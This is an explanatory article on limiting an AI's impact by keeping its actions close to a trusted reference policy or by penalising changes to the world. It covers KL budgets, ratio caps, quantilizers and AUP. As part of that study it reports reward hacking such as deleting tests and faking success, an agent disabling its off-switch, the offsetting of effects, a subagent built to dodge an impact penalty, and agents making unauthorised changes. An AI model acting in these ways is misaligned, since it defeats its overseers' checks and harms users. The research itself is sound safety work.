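# Limiting an AI's impact by holding its actions close to a reference policy

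## What it means to hold an AI close to a reference policy

An AI system that pursues a goal very effectively can do harm nobody intended, because the goal its designers wrote down leaves out much of what they care about. One kind of safeguard keeps the goal but limits how far the AI may depart from a reference policy, which is a way of behaving that people already trust, such as how experienced staff do the same job. If the reference policy would almost never cause a disaster, an AI that stays close enough to it will rarely cause one either.

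Versions of this safeguard are already widely used. Companies that build language models usually start with a model trained to predict human text, then train it further to earn a high score. Many subtract from that score when the model drifts too far from where it started. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that all the leading language models at the time were trained this way.

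### Policies, outcomes and proxy scores

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies too. For example, a buyer's policy might be to pick the usual supplier nine times in ten and try a new one the tenth time. The outcome is whatever happens in the world after the action.

A company might have an AI draft its purchasing plan every quarter. The situation is the current stock, prices and customer orders. An action is one complete draft, covering what to buy, from whom and when to pay, and the outcome is how the company fares after following it. Nobody at the company can write down everything that makes a plan good, because the list would have to include each supplier's reliability, the cash left over for a bad month, and many other things that a buyer would notice only if they went wrong. So the company gives the AI a number that software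 can compute, the forecast saving against last year's spending. This is a proxy score, a measurable objective that the AI optimises and that only approximates what its designers want.

Suppose the reference policy is the habits of the company's own experienced buyers, and it would produce a plan that would ruin the company once in a million drafts. That figure covers all the ruinous plans together, including those nobody has thought of.

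### How optimising a score goes wrong

The forecast saving may be a decent guide to quality among the plans that buyers write. But an AI that searches every possible plan for the highest forecast will soon find very different plans, including some whose savings the forecast overestimates. One such plan might buy no spare parts, which looks good only because the forecast omits the cost of a stopped production line. Buyers almost never write such plans, so the error hardly shows in the forecast's track record and nobody has had a reason to correct it. Because the search keeps the plans with the highest forecasts, it selects for forecast errors as well as real savings.

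The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The count is a reasonable guide at first. But once the department tries to maximise it, its members publish many variations on the same paper, and the count rises while the research gets worse.

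Neth takes the explanation from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, resources are limited and the score covers only some of the features that people value. Moving resources from an omitted feature to a covered one raises the score, so a thorough enough optimiser pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

How much harm follows is less settled. Neth stresses that the theorem describes the long run, and that people may still end up better off than they started if the omitted features cannot fall very far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large gaps between score and goal are. A savings forecast that is always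 slightly off wastes some effort, but one that is very occasionally off by the value of the whole company can do damage.

Reward hacking is when an AI gets a high proxy score in a way its designers did not want. Many current cases involve coding agents, whose score usually depends on whether their code passes hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known tricks, including deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a report of success. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code even though, when asked, they showed that they knew users did not want this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

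Asking a model to behave does not reliably stop reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that one model hacked 80% of the time under the original prompt and 95% of the time under a prompt that told it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### Limiting the departure instead of listing the values

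Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, explain why fixing a goal by adding the missing values gets harder as an AI becomes more capable. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam sorts messages, while a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. The designers would have to rule out that route and others like it, and a more capable AI has more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting the AI's overall impact on the world instead, so that even an AI with a crude goal filters a few more messages and otherwise leaves things alone.

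A definition of low impact still needs some idea of what matters to people, though perhaps a simpler one than a definition of good would need. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) argues that people agree more readily on whether a change is big than on whether it is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact. They add that overestimating impact is safer than underestimating it, since an AI that overestimates the impact of its actions merely does less than it could.

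Researchers have tried to limit an AI's impact in two ways. One penalises the AI for how far it moves the world from a baseline, meaning the course the world would have taken under some default, such as the AI never having been switched on. The other compares the AI's actions with those of a reference policy and does not measure their effects. *Impact Regularization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for crossing a room and makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side. A penalty on effects would count the mess, while a limit on actions would depend on how often a person crossing that room moves that way.

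To penalise effects, an AI needs predictions of the world with and without its action, and its designers need a measure of which differences count. Limiting actions requires only the probability of each action under the AI's policy and under the reference policy. But this comparison ignores consequences, so a harmless purchasing plan that no buyer would ever think of counts as a large departure, while a harmful plan that the buyers draft every quarter counts as none.

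Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a survey of eight open research areas, treat the two approaches separately, as "impact measures" and "mild optimization". Mild optimization means that an AI tries as hard as it needs to and no harder. The simplest attempt at it tells the AI to accept any plan that clears a threshold, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the first such plan may be an extreme one. In their example, an AI is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, which may well clear the threshold. A threshold separates good-enough plans from the rest but doesn't show which of the good-enough plans are ordinary, and a reference policy supplies that information.

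### Which policy to trust

Human behaviour is the natural first candidate for the reference policy. In her 2016 work on the subject, announced in MIRI's *New paper*, Jessica Taylor had in mind something like a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. An AI that chose among the better actions in that set would behave partly like a person and partly like an optimiser.

Nobody has a list of probabilities describing human behaviour, so in practice the reference is often an imitator, a model that has learned to predict what a demonstrator, usually human, would do. Cohen and colleagues show that an AI can be close to the imitator without being close to the people the imitator learned from.

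The reference policy can also be an earlier version of the same AI, from before it began to optimise the score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a second reason for staying close in this case. Designers often build the proxy score from samples of the earlier model's output, so the score is most accurate for behaviour that resembles those samples. Staying close to the earlier model keeps the AI's behaviour in the range where the score is still informative.

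The last candidate is a system already in safe use. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, an online essay, proposes running a potentially harmful model alongside a known-harmless one and blending their output probabilities so that the blend stays close to the harmless model's distribution.

Cohen and colleagues require a trusted reference policy only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The company's buyers can overpay and miss good suppliers and still qualify, as long as they almost never ruin the company. Nobody has to vouch for each action separately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the reference to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even for someone who couldn't certify any single apple. The same work asks where such trusted distributions would come from, which has no general answer.

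The choice of reference also affects how useful the AI can be. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an AI that must stay close to a poor reference will perform poorly unless the proxy score is already good, while a looser limit lets it exploit errors in the score. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that designs that simply optimise less are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of the AI's planning. The plan also gives the intuition in favour of such limits, which is that an AI has to search harder to find a hack than to find the behaviour its designers want.

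### Three strengths of restriction

The least demanding meaning of "close" is that the AI may take only actions the reference policy could produce at all. This rule helps because, as Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, there is no limit to how badly an AI might do if it gives any probability to an action that never occurs in the demonstrations, since they contain no information about that action. But the rule doesn't limit how often the AI takes an action that the reference takes rarely. The buyers would draft a ruinous plan once in a million times, so an AI under this rule alone could draft it every time. If the reference is a language model, the rule excludes almost nothing, because such models give almost every string of text some tiny probability.

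A reader commenting on *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* suggests a stricter variant that allows only the safe model's most likely actions, up to a combined probability of 98%. This works better for choosing from a few actions than for writing long documents. Any particular purchasing plan is very improbable as an exact sequence of words, so the cut-off may not separate sound plans from disastrous ones.

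The strictest of the three is a ratio cap, under which the AI may not take any action with more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. With a cap of ten, the ruinous plans that make up one in a million of the buyers' drafts can make up at most ten in a million of the AI's. This limit holds no matter how large the plans' forecast savings are, and nobody needs to know in advance which plans are ruinous. Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, obeys such a cap by picking at random among the reference policy's best-scoring actions.

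A penalty on average divergence falls between these two. Each plan the AI drafts has one probability under the AI's policy and another under the buyers' policy. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the AI's own drafts. Designers either subtract a multiple of this divergence from the score or set a maximum for it.

Cohen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence to measures that subtract one probability from the other. If an AI regularly does something the reference would almost never do, the divergence keeps rising as the reference's probability shrinks, whereas the difference between the probabilities is almost the same whether the reference's probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The same reader makes the opposite complaint, that logarithms turn huge numbers into small ones. The natural logarithm of a trillion is only about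 28, so if the divergence is just deducted from the score, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it.

The averaging matters as much as the logarithm. An AI might write a ruinous plan once in every thousand drafts, a thousand times as often as the buyers do. If its other 999 drafts look like theirs, the average barely changes.

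## Penalising changes to the world relative to a baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of an AI penalised for its impact as U = u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the size of the impact, and μ is the weight given to impact. They cap u but not R, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any amount of damage. For instance, the purchasing AI's task score might stop rising once savings reached 5%, while every further disruption would still lower U.

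The hard part is to say how to measure R, and from which baseline.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI is never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate the probability of each future if the signal arrives and if it doesn't.

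The two futures would differ everywhere if they were compared exactly, because any action moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a long list of coarse, varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think it would take millions or even billions of these facts to constrain a superintelligent AI. R is the largest difference, over all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the AI on and with it off. Nobody has to measure the facts, since the AI only estimates their probabilities. An AI that gained a great deal of power would probably disturb some of these facts in the process. Once it had enough power, though, it could set every fact on the list to any value, so the penalty has to deter it before then.

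A penalty this broad can also rule out useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something helpful. They don't think this is safe, because one small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no value at which the AI is both useful and safe, because news that it had acted could influence economic policy or AI research, and then even a modest action would have a large impact.

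They therefore look for ways to exempt the effects that people want. In one example, the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random process picks the stock instead. R compares only the worlds in which the chosen stock beats all the others. With the AI off, that happens one time in a thousand, so chance could also have produced the world that results from the AI's success. This is already close to a limit on actions, with the random process as the reference policy.

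### Measuring what the agent can still do

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) replaced the list of facts with a measure of which states of its environment an agent can still reach. A state is one complete arrangement of the environment, such as the position of every object in a room. Its reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90.

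Relative reachability measures how much less reachable each state in the environment is from the agent's current state than from the baseline state, counts any increase as zero, and averages the results. The agent's objective at each step is its score minus a multiple of this average. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact. If the multiple is well chosen, the agent will walk around a vase on its shortest path, because the detour lowers its score only slightly, but will still break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

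The average distinguishes large losses from small ones. A simpler penalty penalises the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act then incurs the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box aside or, on a shorter path, push it into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Neither push is fully reversible, so the simpler penalty was the same for both, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. Under relative reachability, it almost always chose the longer path.

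Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Each is a rule that awards points for being in certain situations. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most points the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later points counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty adds up the changes over all the auxiliary goals:

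Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

Score(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the goals' rewards. The parameter λ has the same role as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ.

The auxiliary goals can be random, and five were enough in Turner and colleagues' tests. They reason that an agent that wrecks a factory's equipment becomes worse at almost anything one might want from the factory, including whatever the agent's designers wanted.

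Unlike relative reachability as Krakovna and colleagues define it, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It would penalise a purchasing AI for obtaining signing authority over all the company's accounts, because that authority would make the AI better able to pursue nearly any goal. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind: an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would never discourage this.

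One of their examples is set in a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between squares. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but it will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal awards one point for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a point by 0.996, the figure Turner and colleagues use in their experiments.

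If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it can stay on forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch at the second step, which Turner and colleagues value at 0.996/(1 − 0.996) = 249. The raw penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. Dividing this by the scale of 249 and multiplying by their usual λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of less than 0.003. Reaching the goal square ends the game and every auxiliary goal with it, so the agent is penalised 0.67 and keeps a net reward of 0.33. This is more than the penalty for disabling the switch, so the agent disables it.

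The penalty is tiny because it compares the two actions before the difference between them has appeared. Turner and colleagues fix this by predicting several steps ahead, assuming the agent does nothing after its first action. If the agent disables the switch and then waits, it is still on. If it only waits, it is shut down and the auxiliary goal is worth nothing. The penalty rises to 250 and the resulting deduction from the agent's reward to about 0.67. This is more than the 0.33 it could gain, so it leaves the switch alone.

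### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works if nothing else changes the world. But with this baseline, the purchasing AI would be penalised for every new contract its colleagues signed, and it could lower its penalty by obstructing them. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under relative reachability and under AUP's measure the agent took the dish off the belt. With no penalty, it usually left the dish there.

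A second option is to compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. In another gridworld, however, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it at every step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

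Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. This baseline has the same fault as in the off-switch example. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent stayed idle, are meant to catch such delayed effects.

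Turner and colleagues compared seven agents on five gridworlds. To pass each one, an agent had to avoid a different behaviour: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a vase back after rescuing it, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
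| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, charging only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

In this comparison, relative reachability used inaction from the start as its baseline and penalised only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their own design choices, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which measure is better.

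The stepwise baseline also has a problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that people sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. Suppose an agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Lindner and colleagues found no baseline that allows this kind of offsetting and prevents the harmful kind.

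They also note that rollouts assume the agent acts once and then does nothing, so a jump is evaluated without counting on the agent's ability to land.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the penalty is measured relative to that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

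### Handing the work to a subagent

In 2020 Armstrong described a way around these penalties in an online essay, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent in a gridworld has the goal of pressing a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, so the penalty depends on how quickly it could get there. The agent builds a second robot, a subagent, and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. Building the robot incurs no penalty, because at every moment the agent could still walk to the red button as fast as before. The agent then stands still, and under the stepwise baseline an agent that does nothing is never penalised, whatever the robot does.

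Rollouts help only partly. If they assume that the agent will follow a particular policy, the agent can program the robot to behave as long as the agent follows that policy and to act without restriction otherwise. This trick fails when the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the agent is actually doing nothing and the robot can't tell the prediction from reality.

A baseline of inaction from the start constrains the robot more, but still less than it constrains the agent. The agent would be penalised for standing next to the red button, because it could then press the button sooner. The robot can stand there without adding to the agent's penalty, provided the agent can't order it to press the button. For the robot, a rule against gaining the power to change something has become a rule against actually changing it. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can lower a penalty on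 its own future options by giving up some of them. A purchasing AI might do this by handing the company's accounts to an outside trading program that takes no instructions.

Armstrong designed these cases by hand, with a single auxiliary goal, and no agent discovered the trick in training. More auxiliary goals would make the trick harder, but he replies that a more capable agent would also have more ways to satisfy them, and that the agent need only lower the penalty, not remove it. A limit on actions would restrict building the robot, as it would anything else the reference policy almost never does.

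### From gridworlds to language-model agents

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent moves among cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and it earns points for creating or removing certain cells. Damage to green cells doesn't affect the score but counts as a side effect. With a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, AUP cut side effects to 27.8%, 63% and 39% of the unpenalised agent's level on three tasks, but only to about 75% on the fourth.

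Turner and colleagues also tested an agent with a plain penalty on cells that differed from their starting state. On the three tasks where the world changed little by itself, this agent did well on side effects, and better than AUP on two of them, though it earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, it usually earned no reward and wandered erratically, while AUP earned 11% more than the unpenalised agent. But the AUP agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough.

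Five years later, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. Meanwhile, side effects have become an everyday problem with AI agents that send email and edit records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one. Among runs that completed the task, the figure was 12.8%. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

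This benchmark compares the agent's changes with a list of what the user permitted, and needs no prediction of what would have happened otherwise. That makes it easy to score, but someone has to write the list for each task, and the result doesn't show how much harm a change did. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents whose users wrongly accuse them of a mistake. The agents then damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs.

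Some safeguards already use a crude form of reachability. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block hard-to-reverse actions and labels that mark a software tool as read-only or destructive.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest descendant of AUP for language models. It keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several weaker models acting as overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. The weight λ rises after each violation and falls after safe steps, so the long-run rate of violations approaches a target the user chooses.

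Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. In one game, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without reducing the reward. A target of 5% cut them to 6.2%, but the reward dropped by about a quarter. The games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the default, which assumes there is already a way to count violations. They add that the method suits ordinary violations better than extremely rare catastrophes, because λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

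### Comparing probabilities instead of single futures

Many real environments are chaotic, which is a problem for every baseline discussed so far. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, and a month later the weather may be different. If the penalty compares one predicted future with another, almost every action counts as having an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent to do nothing unless its designers lower λ enough to let it act, and then to cause harm that the penalty can't distinguish from chaotic noise. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can trace more of the consequences of crossing the room.

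Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing probabilities. Suppose the chance of rain on some day next month is 30% whether or not the robot crosses the room. One simulated future may have rain and the other none, but the impact is zero because the two probabilities are the same. In their own example, a capricious voter settles a very close election because an AI served him apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this effect, though large, shouldn't count because nobody could have predicted it.

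Based on this idea, Lindner and colleagues propose penalising the divergence between two probability distributions over states, one given the agent's actions and the other given the baseline's. Both distributions are averaged over every disturbance from other sources. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had implemented this penalty.

It is not obvious which divergence to use. Armstrong and Levinstein rule out the KL divergence for their own baseline because it is infinite when one distribution includes worlds to which the other gives zero probability, as happens here, where only one distribution includes worlds in which the AI is on. They also consider comparing only the overall shape of the two distributions, on the theory that a powerful AI would concentrate the future on a few outcomes. But under that measure, an AI might produce a distribution that looks similar by every statistic and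 still get the world it wants.

### What each kind of limit requires

The predictions needed for an effect penalty take a lot of computation. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator and calculated the reachability of every state from every other, which they say is impractical beyond gridworlds. AUP avoids comparing all pairs of states, but the agent must still learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal.

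An impact penalty can also easily measure the wrong differences. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant that is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits more oxygen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) avoids this by measuring value directly. It defines an outcome as harmful if it is worse than deploying no agent, and as more catastrophic the closer its value falls to that of a future unrelated to human preferences. A broken vase is therefore harmful but not catastrophic. But the definition requires knowing what people value, and impact measures were meant to work without that knowledge.

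A limit on actions avoids both problems but depends on a trusted policy, and effect penalties often need one too. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a better default, such as following the road, but a default that can steer the car is already a reference policy.

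## How limits on actions limit the probability of outcomes

A limit on actions applies to what an AI does, but its purpose is to protect the state of the world. It is useful only if an AI that acts much like the reference policy also causes disasters about as rarely as that policy would. How far this holds varies widely among the common definitions of "close".

Take one situation, the start of a quarter, and one outcome, the ruin of the company. Write ρ(a) for the probability that the buyers would draft plan a, π(a) for the probability that the AI would, and h(a) for the probability that plan a ruins the company if the company follows it. The probability of ruin under the buyers is

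p = Σₐ ρ(a) h(a)

and under the AI it is Σₐ π(a) h(a). Nobody has to know h. It is the same in both sums, so the AI's risk can exceed the buyers' only because π gives more weight than ρ to dangerous plans.

The weakest limit allows any action the reference might take, and requires only that π(a) be zero wherever ρ(a) is zero. If the buyers could never ruin the company, every plan they might draft has h(a) = 0, and the AI can't ruin it either. But if p is at all above zero, this limit doesn't bound the AI's risk.

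A language model used as the reference almost never has p = 0, because it usually computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) therefore assume in *Anchored Decoding* that any two models with the same vocabulary can produce the same texts.

### The ratio cap

A ratio cap requires π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q for every action, where q is a number between 0 and 1. A cap of ten means q = 0.1. The bound on ruin takes one line:

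Σₐ π(a) h(a) ≤ Σₐ (ρ(a)/q) h(a) = p/q

Each term on the left is at most 1/q times the matching term in the buyers' sum, because h(a) is never negative. The same step works for any cost c(a) that is never negative:

Σₐ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ ρ(a) c(a)

So the AI's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference's. Taylor proved this for quantilizers, which are designed to meet a ratio cap. As MIRI summarised her result, an agent that picks at random from the top tenth of actions has at most ten times the reference's expected cost, and one that picks from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times that cost.

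The cost can include every harm that the proxy score omits. Suppose the buyers' plans cause $500 of such harm on average, counting spoiled stock, annoyed suppliers and rare cases of ruin. Under a cap of ten, the AI's plans cause at most $5,000 on average, even if the most harmful plans happen to have the highest forecast savings.

The bound fails if the omitted effects can also be benefits. If half of the buyers' plans have an unmeasured benefit of $10,000 and the other half an unmeasured cost of $10,000, the buyers' average omitted loss is zero, so the bound would limit the AI's average omitted loss to zero too. But under a cap of two, the AI could draft plans only from the bad half and lose $10,000 every time. Carey extends the bound to this case. If the omitted benefit of an action is at most b, and the reference's average omitted loss is at most k, the AI's average omitted loss is at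 most k/q + (1/q − 1)b. In the example, k is zero, 1/q is two and b is $10,000, so the limit is $10,000, which equals the AI's loss. If the omitted benefits have no upper limit, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same inequality to copyright. It compares a model trained on a copyrighted work with a "safe" model that never had access to it. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable under the trained model as under the safe one, then no set of outputs is either, including the set of all texts that resemble the protected work. This follows from adding up the probabilities of the outputs in the set. The safe model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage, so the trained model will also do so very rarely. The proof doesn't require a definition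 of "resemble", just as limiting the probability of ruinous plans doesn't require a list of them.

### The KL budget

The KL divergence of the AI's policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Some researchers use base 2 instead, which gives the divergence in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

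Suppose a buyer picks the usual supplier nine times in ten and a new one the tenth time. An AI that picks each of them half the time has a divergence from the buyer's policy of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. An AI that always picks the new supplier has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the AI ever does something the buyer never would, the divergence is infinite. So, as Cohen and colleagues point out, any finite KL budget rules out outcomes that are impossible under the reference policy.

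The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and a safety limit has to average over the AI's own actions. Suppose an AI drafts a ruinous plan half the time, while the buyers would do so once in a million times. Averaged over the AI's drafts, the divergence is about 6.2 nats. Averaged over the buyers' drafts, with the ratio inverted, it is only 0.69 nats, because those drafts almost never include the ruinous plan. It would still be 0.69 if the buyers never drafted such a plan.

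A KL budget implies a bound on outcomes because of the data-processing inequality. If two distributions go through the same process, the divergence between the results is never larger than the divergence between the inputs. Here the inputs are the two policies, and the process is everything that turns a plan into an outcome.

The first step is to consider each plan together with its result. The probability that the AI drafts plan a and the company is ruined is π(a)h(a), and the same probability for the buyers is ρ(a)h(a). The h(a) cancels in the ratio of these two probabilities, so the divergence is the same as for plans alone.

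The next step is to ignore the plan and record only whether the company was ruined, which merges many possibilities into two. Merging can't increase the divergence. The divergence can also be written as the average of r ln r over the reference's behaviour, where r is the ratio of the AI's probability to the reference's. Merging replaces the ratios within each group with their average, and because the curve r ln r bends upwards, its value at the average ratio is never more than the average of its values.

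If y is the probability of ruin under the AI and K is the KL budget, it follows that

y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The left side is zero at y = p and rises with y until it reaches ln(1/p) at y = 1, as *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes in deriving worst cases of the same form. The highest risk the budget allows is the y at which the left side equals K. This y has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly. If p is one in a million and K is 10 nats, the highest risk is about 76%.

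An AI can reach this limit. Suppose each plan either certainly ruins the company or certainly doesn't. The AI drafts ruinous plans 76% of the time and sound plans otherwise, choosing plans within each group in the same proportions as the buyers. In the extreme case, it drafts only ruinous plans, still in the buyers' proportions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the divergence of such a distribution as exactly ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the buyers ruin the company. If p is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, so a KL budget of 14 nats would allow the AI to ruin the company every time.

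### Why the KL budget is so much looser

A ratio cap of e¹⁰, about 22,000, limits the probability of ruin to 2.2% if that probability is one in a million under the reference policy. The cap is stricter than the 10-nat budget it resembles, because it keeps the logarithm of every ratio, not just the average, at or below 10.

The two limits differ because the KL budget applies to an average over the AI's drafts. To ruin the company 76% of the time, the AI must draft ruinous plans about 763,000 times as often as the buyers do, which the ratio cap forbids. The logarithm of 763,000 is 13.5, but in the KL average it counts only for the 76% of drafts that are ruinous, so it contributes 10.3. The AI drafts each sound plan only about a quarter as often as the buyers do, so the logarithms for those plans are negative and lower the total to 10.

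A ratio cap always implies a KL budget, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control*, because KL divergence is the average log ratio, and an average can't exceed the largest value. But a KL budget doesn't imply a ratio cap, since even a tiny budget allows enormous ratios on actions the AI takes rarely enough. If p is one in a million, a budget of 1 nat allows a 9.5% chance of ruin, and a budget of 0.1 nats allows a 1.2% chance. Ratio caps of about 2.7 and 1.1, whose logarithms equal these budgets, would keep the chance of ruin below three in a million.

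A safer reference also helps much less under a KL budget. A slightly looser form of the bound shows why:

y ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The limit under the 10-nat budget depends on the logarithm of the reference's risk, so it falls slowly as the reference becomes safer. If the buyers became a thousand times safer, ruining the company once in a billion drafts, this limit would fall only from 76% to 52%, while the ratio cap's limit would fall a thousandfold, from 2.2% to 0.0022%.

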